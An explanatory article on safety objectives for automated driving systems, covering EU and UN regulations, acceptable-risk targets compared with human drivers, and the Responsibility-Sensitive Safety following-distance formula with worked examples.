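# Safety objectives for autonomous vehicles: the rules of safe driving and how safety is shown

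## What an automated driving system does and what can go wrong

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human supervising. Sensors measure the surroundings, computers choose a path and a speed, and actuators steer and brake. Taxis with these systems now carry paying passengers in American and Chinese cities and in Dubai. Developers must decide how the car should drive, such as how much room to leave behind a truck or how fast to enter a bend. They must also show regulators and the public that it drives that way reliably enough to share the road.

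### The driving task

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of automated driving systems (ADS) in the EU, the driving task includes steering and braking, monitoring the road (detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events), responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. It excludes choosing the destination, waypoints or time of a trip. For example, a passenger may ask to go to the airport, and the ADS then chooses every lane, gap and speed on the way. The first global regulations on these systems, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, have much the same scope. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the ADS handles all driving tasks, including steering, accelerating, decelerating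 and signalling.

In 2022 the European Commission distinguished "operational" driving functions from "tactical" ones by time alone, with operational functions running over milliseconds and tactical ones over seconds. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, an amendment of March 2026, replaced the time scales with descriptions. An operational function now controls the vehicle's motion by making tiny changes in steering, braking and acceleration to keep it in its lane or at a proper distance from others, and by reacting immediately to avoid a crash. A tactical function perceives the surroundings and governs manoeuvres, including whether to overtake, when to begin and what speed to choose. A car can do one well and the other badly, for example by holding its lane to within a few centimetres but pulling out to overtake when there is no room.

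Engineers usually describe an ADS as a loop of sensing, planning and acting that repeats many times a second. Cameras, radar and, on many vehicles, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) take measurements. Software turns these into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a class such as "cyclist", and estimates where the car itself is. The planning software then forecasts where each object will be over the next few seconds, compares possible paths and selects one. The steering, motor and brakes move the car along that path, and the sensors measure the result. An error early in the loop affects the later stages, because the planner can only allow for objects that the sensing stage has detected. Some newer systems do most of this in a single neural network, which makes the stages harder to tell apart but doesn't change the driving task.

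### Where the system drives, and who supervises

A maker designs an ADS for certain places, roads, weather, times of day and traffic. These conditions make up its operational design domain (ODD), which can be narrow. The three uses that the European Commission covered in 2022 were driving within a predefined area, driving a fixed route between two hubs, and parking without a driver. The 2026 amendment caps the speed for parking at 30 km/h. Evidence about safety holds only for the ODD in which it was gathered, so a good record on dry city streets is little help in judging how the same car would handle snow.

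The system must also detect when it is about to leave its ODD, and its estimate of its own position can be wrong. Under the European Commission's parking rules, a car that appears to have left its ODD only because of a brief positioning error may continue once the system has confirmed its location.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades automation from level 0 to level 5. Up to level 2, a human drives with assistance and must supervise throughout. At level 3, the system drives but may prompt the human to take over. A level 4 system drives within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to operate in, and can stop safely without human help. A level 5 system would do the same without ODD limits.

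Driverless taxis are level 4. The assistance features in many private cars are level 2, however capable they seem, and a UN regulation on such features leaves the driver responsible at all times for controlling the vehicle and monitoring its surroundings. People may still assist an ADS. Under the EU's 2022 rules, a remote operator may ask the system to begin a safe stop, or may confirm a manoeuvre that the system has proposed while the car is stationary, but may not drive the car.

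In late 2026 the largest American operator is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In October it had roughly 4,000 cars (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*) and worked in 15 metropolitan areas (Herger 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). State data show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Tesla's service is smaller and harder to measure. The company announced 10 million autonomous miles on December 2, but Kothari wrote that it was unclear whether the total included supervised driving (*Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Three months earlier Tesla had put its unsupervised miles at just over one million (James 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). In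 late November it had 1,107 Cybercabs, which have no pedals or steering wheel, registered in Texas, but riders had logged only 518 of them (Hale 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). By Lambert's count, Waymo was driving seven times as many miles a week nationally as Tesla in October (2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Baidu's Apollo Go, which is based in China, was present in 30 cities by October and covered about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, a figure that does not separate driverless trips from those with a safety driver (杨 2026, *百度Q3财报*). The International Energy Agency counted 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States together in 2025 (The Straits Times 2026, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*).

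### Speed, braking and time

Most rules of safe driving can be reduced to arithmetic with a few quantities. Engineers give speed in metres per second; 20 m/s is 72 km/h, or about 45 miles per hour. Deceleration is the speed a vehicle loses each second, so a car that brakes at 6 m/s² slows from 20 m/s to 14 m/s in the first second. Engineers often express deceleration as a share of *g*, the acceleration of a falling object, which is about 9.81 m/s², so braking at 6 m/s² is about 0.61 g. That is firm braking. Good tyres on dry asphalt allow more, while ice allows far less.

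Response time is the delay between the moment a danger arises and the moment the vehicle begins to act on it. In an ADS it covers the time to detect the danger, compute a response and build up pressure in the brakes. During that delay the car travels on at full speed. The stopping distance therefore has two parts:

stopping distance = speed × response time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

A car moving at 20 m/s with a response time of 0.5 s travels 20 × 0.5 = 10 m before it starts to brake. Braking at 6 m/s² takes another 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 m, so the car needs 43.3 m to stop.

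Each of the following changes, made on its own, lengthens the stopping distance. Increasing the response time from 0.5 s to 1.5 s adds 20 m. A slippery road that cuts the deceleration from 6 m/s² to 3 m/s² adds 33.3 m. Increasing the speed from 20 m/s to 30 m/s more than doubles the total, to 90 m, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

Time to collision is the number of seconds until two road users would meet if neither changed speed or path. When one vehicle follows another, the European Commission defines it as the distance between them divided by the difference in their speeds. A car at 20 m/s that is 50 m behind a truck at 10 m/s has a time to collision of 5 s. When paths cross, it is the car's distance to the other road user's line of movement divided by the car's own speed.

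Time to collision is a useful measure, but it misses some dangerous situations. If one car follows another 5 m behind and both travel at exactly 20 m/s, the time to collision is undefined because the gap is not closing, yet hard braking by the front car would almost certainly cause a crash.

### Nominal, critical and failure situations

Regulators sort what happens on the road into three kinds of situation, because they require different behaviour in each.

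A nominal situation is ordinary traffic, where the car interacts with other road users and nothing is urgent. In one test in the EU's parking rules, for example, the automated car is about to leave its space and must give way to a car driving past. For the Commission, what counts as nominal depends on what is reasonably foreseeable inside the ODD. An icy road is therefore a nominal situation for a car designed for winter driving, while any other car has reason to stop.

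A critical situation is one that calls for prompt action to prevent harm, such as when someone runs out from between two parked vans. The European Commission's definition also covers heavy rain, low sun that dazzles the cameras, and miscommunication. The requirements for the car depend on the setting. In a car park, where speeds are low, the Commission requires the system to avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in its direction of travel, including those that cut in or cross. This rule would be unworkable at 20 m/s, because the car needs 43.3 m to stop and a person can step out closer than that.

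In a failure situation, something in the vehicle itself stops working, such as one of several forward cameras. The right response depends on how safely the car can still drive. If the other sensors still cover the view well enough, the car may drive on normally. Otherwise, it has to switch to its fallback, which ends in a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash.

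The same division appears in the *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), which the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) is preparing to accompany the global rules. A French government document, DGITM (2022), uses the plainer categories of nominal operation, accident avoidance and fallback.

### Broken parts, bad judgement and human behaviour

Car engineers have dealt with broken parts longer than with any other cause of crashes. The European Commission distinguishes a fault, an abnormal condition in hardware or software, from a failure, in which a component stops behaving as intended because of a fault. A corroded connector has a fault, but it may carry its signal for months before it fails. Aircraft and ordinary cars already use the same remedies: sturdier parts, duplicates of the important ones, and software that checks for faults before they cause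 failures.

An ADS can also cause harm when every part works. Suppose the car from the stopping example is travelling at 20 m/s when a pedestrian steps into its lane 45 m ahead and stays there. The car needs 43.3 m to stop, so it stops with 1.7 m to spare. If the software at first classifies the pedestrian as a drifting plastic bag and corrects the error half a second later, the response time grows from 0.5 s to 1 s. The car then covers 20 m before it brakes. Braking at 6 m/s² over the remaining 25 m slows it only to 10 m/s, so it hits the pedestrian at 36 km/h.

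The planning software can make a bad decision even when the sensors measure everything correctly. Suppose the car is waiting to turn across an oncoming lane and needs 5 s to complete the turn and clear that lane. An oncoming car is 80 m away at 20 m/s and will arrive in 4 s. The sensors measure both the distance and the speed correctly, but the planner forecasts that the other driver will slow to an average of 15 m/s and arrive in 5.3 s, so it begins the turn. The other driver does not slow down. After 4 s the automated car is still in the lane, and the two cars collide unless the other driver brakes in time. No part of the automated car had failed, and the situation was nominal until it began to turn.

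Problems of this second kind are hard to find in advance because they are not faults. Engineers can learn how often a brake pump fails by running a thousand of them until they wear out, but nobody has a complete list of the scenes a car will meet or the ways its software might misread them. Fog, shadows, sunlight and poor road infrastructure add to the possibilities. The Commission says it does not rely on performance requirements and tests alone because these systems are complex. Manufacturers must also document that the system is free of unreasonable risk, which the Commission defines as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable transport services and situations within the ODD.

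People inside and outside the car are the remaining source of harm. A passenger may open a door in moving traffic or grab the steering wheel while the system is driving. If a self-parking car is not designed to operate with occupants, the 2026 rules allow it to operate only when no person or animal is inside. They also require the system to go directly to a minimal risk condition when it recognises misuse. Other road users run red lights, walk along motorways and misread what an empty car is about to do.

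The Commission groups misjudgement by the system and misuse by people under "operational safety", because in both cases harm occurs without any fault in the system. It includes only human misuse and errors that are "reasonably foreseeable". What counts as foreseeable is open to argument, but probably less than a maker might hope, because in a city with hundreds of driverless taxis, somebody will step in front of one to see whether it stops.

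## How safe is safe enough

Nobody can build a car that will never be in a crash. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car surrounded by traffic, which cannot stop a neighbouring car from steering into it. Regulators and manufacturers therefore have to choose an acceptable level of risk. Most describe that level by comparison with a human driver, and a few have put a number on it.

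Engineers define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and they call a system safe when the remaining risk is tolerable. People often use the word more strictly in everyday speech. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* that dictionaries tend to define safety as the complete absence of danger. A developer could meet that definition only by keeping the car parked. Even a less strict standard, under which the car drives very slowly and never turns across traffic, gives up much of the mobility that people want from it.

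### The wording of the standards

The UN rules of June 2026 require an automated driving system to be free from unreasonable risk and its safety to be "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British consultation paper, quotes this wording from the draft. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the comparison with a driver as the key to keeping unreasonable risk down. The UN regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

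The drafters left manufacturers some freedom to interpret "competent and careful". In May 2026, Britain proposed explanatory text under which each manufacturer would explain how it applies the phrase. The text appears in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). One manufacturer might simulate a reference driver, while another might list the behaviours of a good driver and show that its car behaves that way.

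The European Commission's definition of unreasonable risk is looser because it compares an ADS with "a manually driven vehicle in comparable transportation services and situations", without requiring that the vehicle be driven competently or carefully. Nolte and colleagues attribute those adverbs to both the EU act and an older UN regulation on lane keeping, but the published EU definition lacks them. They appear instead in an annex, which requires the maker to set its acceptance criteria in light of accident data, the performance of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles" and the state of the art. Because the definition refers to comparable services, a driverless shuttle that replaces a bus has to match professional bus drivers, whose passengers are already very safe.

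In a footnote to the same annex, the Commission suggests an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, for the market introduction of these systems. It bases the figure on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that no unreasonable risk results. The Commission's amendment of March 2026 changed neither the definition nor the footnote.

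Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write a Statement of Safety Principles with two aims. The first is that the safety of authorised vehicles is "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". The second is that safety on British roads "will be better as a result of the use of authorised automated vehicles" than without them. A fleet could meet one aim and fail the other. If driverless cars had 30% fewer deaths per mile but cheap rides led people to travel 50% more miles, total deaths would rise by 5% (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05).

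The statement is still a draft. The Department for Transport published it on 17 June 2026 and proposed that autonomous vehicles be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, the lower of the two levels that the Act permits. The consultation ran until 9 September. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expected the final text to go to Parliament in 2027. The statement takes effect only if both Houses approve it.

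Germany first considered the balance of harm across all traffic. The federal transport ministry (BMVI) appointed an ethics commission and published its 20 guidelines in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). According to a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, automated driving is "an ethical imperative if the systems cause fewer accidents than human drivers". The commission called this reduction in accidents a positive balance of risk, and engineers now usually say positive risk balance. *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a 2019 white paper by car makers and suppliers, adopted the idea and defined it as lower remaining risk in traffic, including "fewer crashes on average compared to an average human driver".

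### Deaths per hour and deaths per mile

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors, of the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed a far stricter number than the EU's. They put the human death rate at 10⁻⁶ per hour of driving and thought it reasonable to assume that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. That gives 10⁻⁹, or one death in a billion hours. They took their inspiration from airbags and aviation, where, they write, 10⁻⁹ is the probability that a wing will spontaneously come off in mid-air.

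Crash statistics usually give deaths per mile, so a comparison needs an assumed speed:

deaths per 100 million miles = deaths per hour × 100,000,000 / average speed in mph

At 30 mph, the speed Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use, the EU's indicative figure becomes 10⁻⁷ × 100,000,000 / 30 = 0.33 deaths per 100 million miles. For human driving, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. Great Britain has about 1,600 road deaths a year over roughly 330 billion vehicle miles, or about 0.5 per 100 million miles.

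| Rate | Deaths per hour | Deaths per 100 million miles, at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Human driving, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put it in 2017 | 10⁻⁶ | 3.3 |
| Human driving, United States, 2024 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 |
| Human driving, Great Britain | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.5 |
| European Commission, indicative | 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 |
| Mobileye's target | 10⁻⁹ | 0.0033 |

Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, and roughly 39,000 people died on their roads in 2024. At the EU's rate, the same mileage would produce about 11,000 deaths, and at Mobileye's, about 110. The table also suggests that Mobileye overestimated the death rate for human drivers. At 30 mph, its estimate is nearly three times the American rate for 2024, so a car that met its target would be about 360 times safer than American drivers.

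A target per hour allows more deaths per mile at lower speeds, even though cars most often meet pedestrians when driving slowly in cities. A taxi in dense traffic may average 15 mph, and at that speed the EU's hourly rate allows 0.67 deaths per 100 million miles, which is worse than the British average. At 60 mph on a motorway, it allows 0.17.

These rates also cover different sets of deaths. National statistics include everyone killed in a crash, whoever caused it. Mobileye's target covers deaths that follow from an unsafe decision by the automated car, so a car that met it could still be in fatal crashes that other drivers cause. The factor of a thousand rests on a guess about what the public will tolerate. Passengers in several cities have since ridden in driverless taxis, although no fleet has driven close to the 30 billion miles over which the target would allow a single death.

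### Which driver to beat

"Safer than a human" can mean several things. When the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland advised on the British legislation, they consulted the public on three versions: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, and safer than the average driver overall. Everyone who responded wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general. Beyond that they disagreed, and the Commissions left the choice to ministers.

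The average is the lowest of the three bars because it includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Suppose, for illustration, that human driving causes 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, and that impaired and distracted drivers cover 10% of those miles but account for half the deaths. The other drivers account for 0.6 deaths over 90 million miles, or 0.67 per 100 million. An autonomous car with a rate of 0.96 would be 20% safer than the average driver but over 40% more dangerous than a sober, attentive one.

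An expert driver is a still higher standard. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a test for lane-keeping systems in which the "careful and competent driver" drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, which few motorists could do. The Dutch and British authorities use almost the same words for their benchmark, but they may expect very different levels of safety.

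British law already judges people's driving against the standard of a careful and competent driver, according to *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, a study for the Department for Transport. In six workshops, members of the public gave the phrase moderate support, and liked it more once they understood that it meant better than average. An earlier government consultation found 56% of respondents in favour and 39% against. Some critics wanted a higher standard, and others doubted that automated vehicles could meet even this one.

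Statistics on careful and competent drivers are scarce because crash databases rarely record whether a driver was generally careful. The Department for Transport therefore wants to judge behaviour, including how well a car controls its speed, anticipates hazards and deals with other road users. It rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because British trials will be too small for some years to show whether a car meets it, and crash figures become available only after the decision to authorise the car.

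That approach is practical, but it relies on the department's expectation that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers are. This inference usually works for people. An examiner who sees a learner give way to a cyclist can assume the learner would also give way to a cyclist carrying a ladder. Software may handle the ordinary cyclist perfectly but misread the one with the ladder, so good behaviour on a test route is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere than it would be for a person.

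### The case for releasing cars early

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made the best-known case against a high safety threshold in their 2017 report *The Enemy of Good*. They compared releasing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Over the long run, waiting did not save lives in any of the futures they modelled, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

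A hypothetical country has 40,000 road deaths a year, and automated cars could take over a fifth of the driving, which accounts for 8,000 of those deaths. Cars that are 10% safer would save 800 lives a year. If the country instead waits ten years for cars that are 90% safer, it loses the 8,000 lives that the earlier cars would have saved. If experience on the road speeds up development, so that early release brings the better cars after five years, the country saves 800 lives a year for five years and 7,200 a year for the next five, or 40,000 in all. Most of that gain depends on the assumption that experience on the road speeds up development.

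The same calculation can also favor waiting. If an early car kills someone in a shocking way and public anger delays the better car by two years, the delay leads to 14,400 more deaths, which is more than the modest car would have prevented in ten years. A maker may also be wrong about how safe its car is, because a 10% advantage in deaths is far too small to detect before release. A car that turned out to be 10% worse than the average driver would cause 800 more deaths a year. The case for early release is therefore strong when makers learn quickly and the safety estimate is sound, but weak when there is little evidence for the estimate.

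British officials similarly argue that a standard higher than "careful and competent" would add to the UN requirements, delay authorisation and so delay the safety benefits. Companies told them that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard. That objection is only partly convincing, because "careful and competent" has no agreed measure either. One respondent also worried that human drivers might drive more aggressively around an overcautious car.

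Waymo, the leading company, may no longer face the choice RAND described between deploying a slightly safer car now and a much safer one later. The Department for Transport cites research by Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers, over 56.7 million driverless miles to January 2025. That is too few miles to tell much about deaths, since average American driving would produce fewer than one over the same distance. But if the advantage in injuries carries over to deaths even in part, Waymo is well past the 10% mark. A newcomer with a small fleet and no record still faces RAND's choice.

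### What an average can hide

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long criticised comparing averages alone. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, note that companies typically state positive risk balance as a lower death rate. They want the comparison to match the car's ODD, include injuries, and consider who bears the risk. For example, a driverless taxi that operates only in a sunny suburb should not get credit for beating a national rate that includes icy country roads at night.

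Who bears the risk is the hardest question to answer with a single rate. Suppose human driving in a city kills 0.8 vehicle occupants and 0.2 pedestrians per 100 million miles, and an automated fleet replaces it and kills 0.4 of each. The total falls from 1.0 to 0.8, a positive risk balance, but the pedestrian death rate doubles. Risk could also rise in one district while falling across the city, for instance if the software performed worse on that district's narrow, badly lit streets. In either case, the people who face the extra risk may never ride in the cars.

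A lower total can also hide crashes of a kind that people hardly ever cause. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 m as it tried to pull over. A careful driver would have known that someone might be under the car. Koopman and Widen object in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that the industry's usual definitions of acceptable risk give developers "an outsized vote", although they acknowledge that these definitions also refer to legal and social criteria.

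People who favor judging safety by the average can reply that every life saved counts equally, and that giving every group a veto could block a technology that would save thousands of lives. Airbags are a fair precedent, since early designs killed some children in front seats but saved many more people overall, and regulators kept airbags and had manufacturers change them. But the fix worked because investigators separated the children's deaths from the total. The average is therefore a poor guide to what needs fixing, even if it is the right basis for the final decision.

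Several authorities have responded by combining tests. The European Commission requires a maker to show that its system does not increase risk, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. It also forbids designs that give occupants' lives priority over those of people outside the car. Under the British draft, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", though nobody has yet said how large an increase would be disproportionate. Waymo also combines measures, and its engineers have described release criteria that cover predicted crash risk, performance in collision-avoidance tests and compliance with traffic rules.

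Combined targets are harder to check because each division of the data leaves fewer human crashes to compare with, and for a rare scenario there may be no reliable human crash rate. Koopman and Wagner accept that a maker will have to decide on release before it has enough crash data. They propose an approach called positive trust balance, in which the maker releases the cars on the strength of sound engineering, a practicable amount of testing and a good safety culture, with a firm commitment to monitor them closely afterwards and correct what goes wrong. This requires more than a promise but less than proof that the cars are safe. It allows fairly early release but depends heavily on the company's honesty.

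Other industries also apply a test called *ALARP*, one of the criteria in *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023), which requires reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this test, a maker that could prevent more deaths with a cheap extra sensor would have to fit it, even if its car were already safer than human drivers. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) made a similar demand in its comments on the draft EU rules, asking for the minimum standard to cover serious injuries as well as deaths and to become stricter over time.

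The last request is reasonable because the human benchmark is changing too. The British government aims to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured on the roads by 65% by 2035, from a baseline of 2022 to 2024. If it succeeds and traffic stays level, a car that only matched the average driver of the baseline years would be nearly three times as dangerous in 2035 as the traffic around it.

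## Following: the gap to the vehicle ahead

On a motorway, a car spends most of its time behind another vehicle. German traffic law, in the translation used in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022), requires a gap large enough "to allow stopping behind it even if it brakes suddenly". A driver can meet this rule with a sensible estimate, but an ADS needs a figure in metres for every combination of the two vehicles' speeds. Its maker therefore has to decide how hard the vehicle ahead might brake and how hard its own car can be relied on to brake.

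The best-known formula for the gap is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed for Mobileye in 2017. RSS states five common-sense principles mathematically, and the first is not to hit someone from behind.

### The formula, term by term

RSS starts from a bad moment. The front car brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The car behind needs time to respond, and happens to be accelerating during that time. Then it brakes too, but less hard than the front car. The gap is safe if the rear car still stops without touching the front one. Measured from bumper to bumper, that takes

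d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f the speed of the front car and ρ the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a before it responds, and afterwards slows by at least b_min. The front car slows by at most b_max.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The table gives the gap for a rear car that is guaranteed to brake at 5 m/s² and for one guaranteed to brake at only 4 m/s².

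| Term | Meaning | Metres, b_min = 5 | Metres, b_min = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_r·ρ | Travel during the response time | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| ½·a·ρ² | Extra travel from accelerating | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2·b_min) | Rear car's braking distance | 99.2 | 124.0 |
| − v_f² / (2·b_max) | Front car's braking distance | −56.2 | −56.2 |
| d | Required gap | 58.4 | 83.2 |

The acceleration adds more to the gap than its own row shows, because it also raises the speed from which the rear car must stop, from 30 to 31.5 m/s. The two effects together add nearly 10 m. The ADS controls this acceleration, and if the software could guarantee that the car never accelerates during its response time, the gap in the first case would fall to about 49 m.

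The braking rate b_min is a minimum, and a car may well be able to brake harder. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes it as the maximum comfortable braking rate, which leaves harder braking available for emergencies. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while it stops. Without this term, the gap would be 115 m, enough even if the front car stopped instantly. Most of the 58 m comes from the difference between the two braking rates. If both cars braked at 8 m/s², 21 m would be enough. *ScenePilot* (2026) likewise attributes the formula's caution mainly to the response time, during which the rear car may accelerate, and to the low braking rate assumed for that car.

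The formula compares only where the two cars stop. That is sufficient when b_min is smaller than b_max, because the gap is then smallest at either the start or the end. It can fail when the rear car has the better brakes. If the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front vehicle at 5 m/s², with the other values unchanged, the formula gives zero because the rear car would stop in a shorter distance. But the front vehicle begins to slow half a second earlier, so the cars would collide while braking unless they started at least 3.7 m apart. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) adds a special case to the formula for collisions that happen before the rear car has stopped.

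### Dangerous situations and the proper response

In RSS, a situation in a single lane is dangerous as soon as the gap is smaller than d. With several lanes, it is dangerous only if the cars are also too close sideways. Under the first set of values above, two cars cruising 50 m apart at 30 m/s are in a dangerous situation even if the front driver doesn't intend to brake and no crash is about to happen.

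The rear car must then make the proper response. During the response time, it must not accelerate by more than a. After that, it must brake by at least b_min until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still too small, it must not set off. The front car must not brake harder than b_max. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a rear car that always responds this way never hits the front car, as long as the front car keeps to its braking limit and doesn't reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves that the RSS conditions are optimal.

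The condition is practical because the car can check it using only present speeds and positions, without predicting what the other driver will do. The car can also treat each neighbouring car separately and then obey the strictest resulting limit. The condition also flags the short, steady gaps that time to collision misses.

### Two seconds, and the gaps in UN Regulation 157

Many drivers learn to stay two seconds behind the vehicle in front, which is 60 m at 30 m/s. That is almost exactly the RSS gap for a car sure to brake at 5 m/s², but the two match only near that speed, because a two-second gap grows in proportion to speed while braking distance grows with the square of speed.

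Regulators have mostly set the minimum gap in seconds. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on motorways and similar roads until they ask the driver to take over. The car must keep a minimum time gap that rises from 1.0 s at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 s at 60 km/h. Above 60 km/h, up to the limit of 130 km/h, the system must follow the distance rules of the country it is in. The RSS columns below use the same values as before.

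| Speed of both cars | RSS, b_min = 5 | RSS, b_min = 4 | Two seconds | Regulation 157, cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 6.2 m | 7.5 m | 11.1 m | 6.7 m |
| 40 km/h | 14.1 m | 18.1 m | 22.2 m | 15.6 m |
| 60 km/h | 24.4 m | 32.6 m | 33.3 m | 26.7 m |
| 108 km/h | 58.4 m | 83.2 m | 60.0 m | national rule |
| 130 km/h | 78.4 m | 113.7 m | 72.2 m | national rule |

At low speeds the UN minimum gap is slightly longer than the less cautious RSS gap and leaves room for a fairly calm stop. Suppose the front car brakes at 10 m/s² from 60 km/h and the automated car responds after 0.5 s. Starting at the UN minimum of 26.7 m behind, the automated car needs to brake at only 4.3 m/s², which is below the regulation's 5 m/s² threshold for an emergency manoeuvre. The regulation separately requires the system to avoid hitting a leading vehicle that brakes with its full force. Buses and lorries need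 longer gaps, up to 2.4 s (40 m) at 60 km/h, and in the same example a lorry would have to brake at about 3 m/s².

Because national rules take over at 60 km/h, the same system may follow at different distances on either side of a border. Germany's "half the speedometer" rule of thumb sets the gap in metres at half the speed in km/h, or 54 m at 108 km/h. According to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), German law treats a gap below 0.9 s as endangering others, and driving manuals recommend 3 s. At 108 km/h, the gap recommended to learners is 90 m, more than three times the 27 m below which drivers can be penalised.

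### What a car may assume about others

Each of these gaps depends on an assumption about how hard the vehicle in front can brake. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) explains why the physical maximum is a poor choice. A race car brakes far harder than a family car, and an ADS that assumed the strongest brakes on the market would follow every vehicle at the distance needed behind a race car.

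IEEE 2846, a standard published by the professional body IEEE in April 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model such as RSS has to take into account. IEEE (2022) explained in an overview that these assumptions should cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, meaning behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. The assumptions are expressed as limits on motion. For a car behind another road user, the standard lists one assumption, an upper limit on how hard the road user in front will brake. For a car with traffic behind it as well, the model must also include the follower's greatest acceleration, least braking and longest response time.

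The standard lists these quantities but leaves their values to manufacturers and regulators. The same overview found only two such assumptions in regulations at the time: the 5 m/s² threshold in Regulation 157, and a German rule under which an automated vehicle may assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². Using 10 instead of 8 m/s² in the first worked example lengthens the gap from 58 m to 70 m.

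Two cars could therefore both comply with IEEE 2846 and keep very different distances, if one assumed that the vehicle ahead brakes at 6 m/s² and the other assumed 10. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) argues that IEEE 2846 has no procedure for assessing conformity, doesn't prescribe how the automated car itself should behave and doesn't guarantee that conforming vehicles are safe with one another. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) adds that the standard doesn't specify how the assumptions should change with the ODD. According to IEEE's working-group page, the standard doesn't cover errors in perception or prediction. It is useful mainly because it makes companies write down their assumptions, which an assessor can then challenge.

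IEEE (2026) reported in May that an amendment to the standard covering more scenarios and road users was available as an approved draft, and that a companion document from April 2025 gives step-by-step guidance on applying the assumptions. Eight companies vote in the group, including Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia but not Mobileye.

### Choosing the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the values, because setting them means deciding what one driver may expect of another. In practice, researchers have mostly chosen their own. Hasuo quotes an example with a short response time and modest braking. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses a braking rate for the rear car chosen so that the RSS gap roughly matches the customary half-the-speedometer rule. Elli (2021) fitted the formula to recorded American driving and obtained a response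 time of 1.92 s, then replaced it with an assumed 0.5 s for an automated car.

| Values | ρ (s) | a (m/s²) | b_min (m/s²) | b_max (m/s²) | Gap at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* | 0.6 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 53 m |
| First worked example | 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 58 m |
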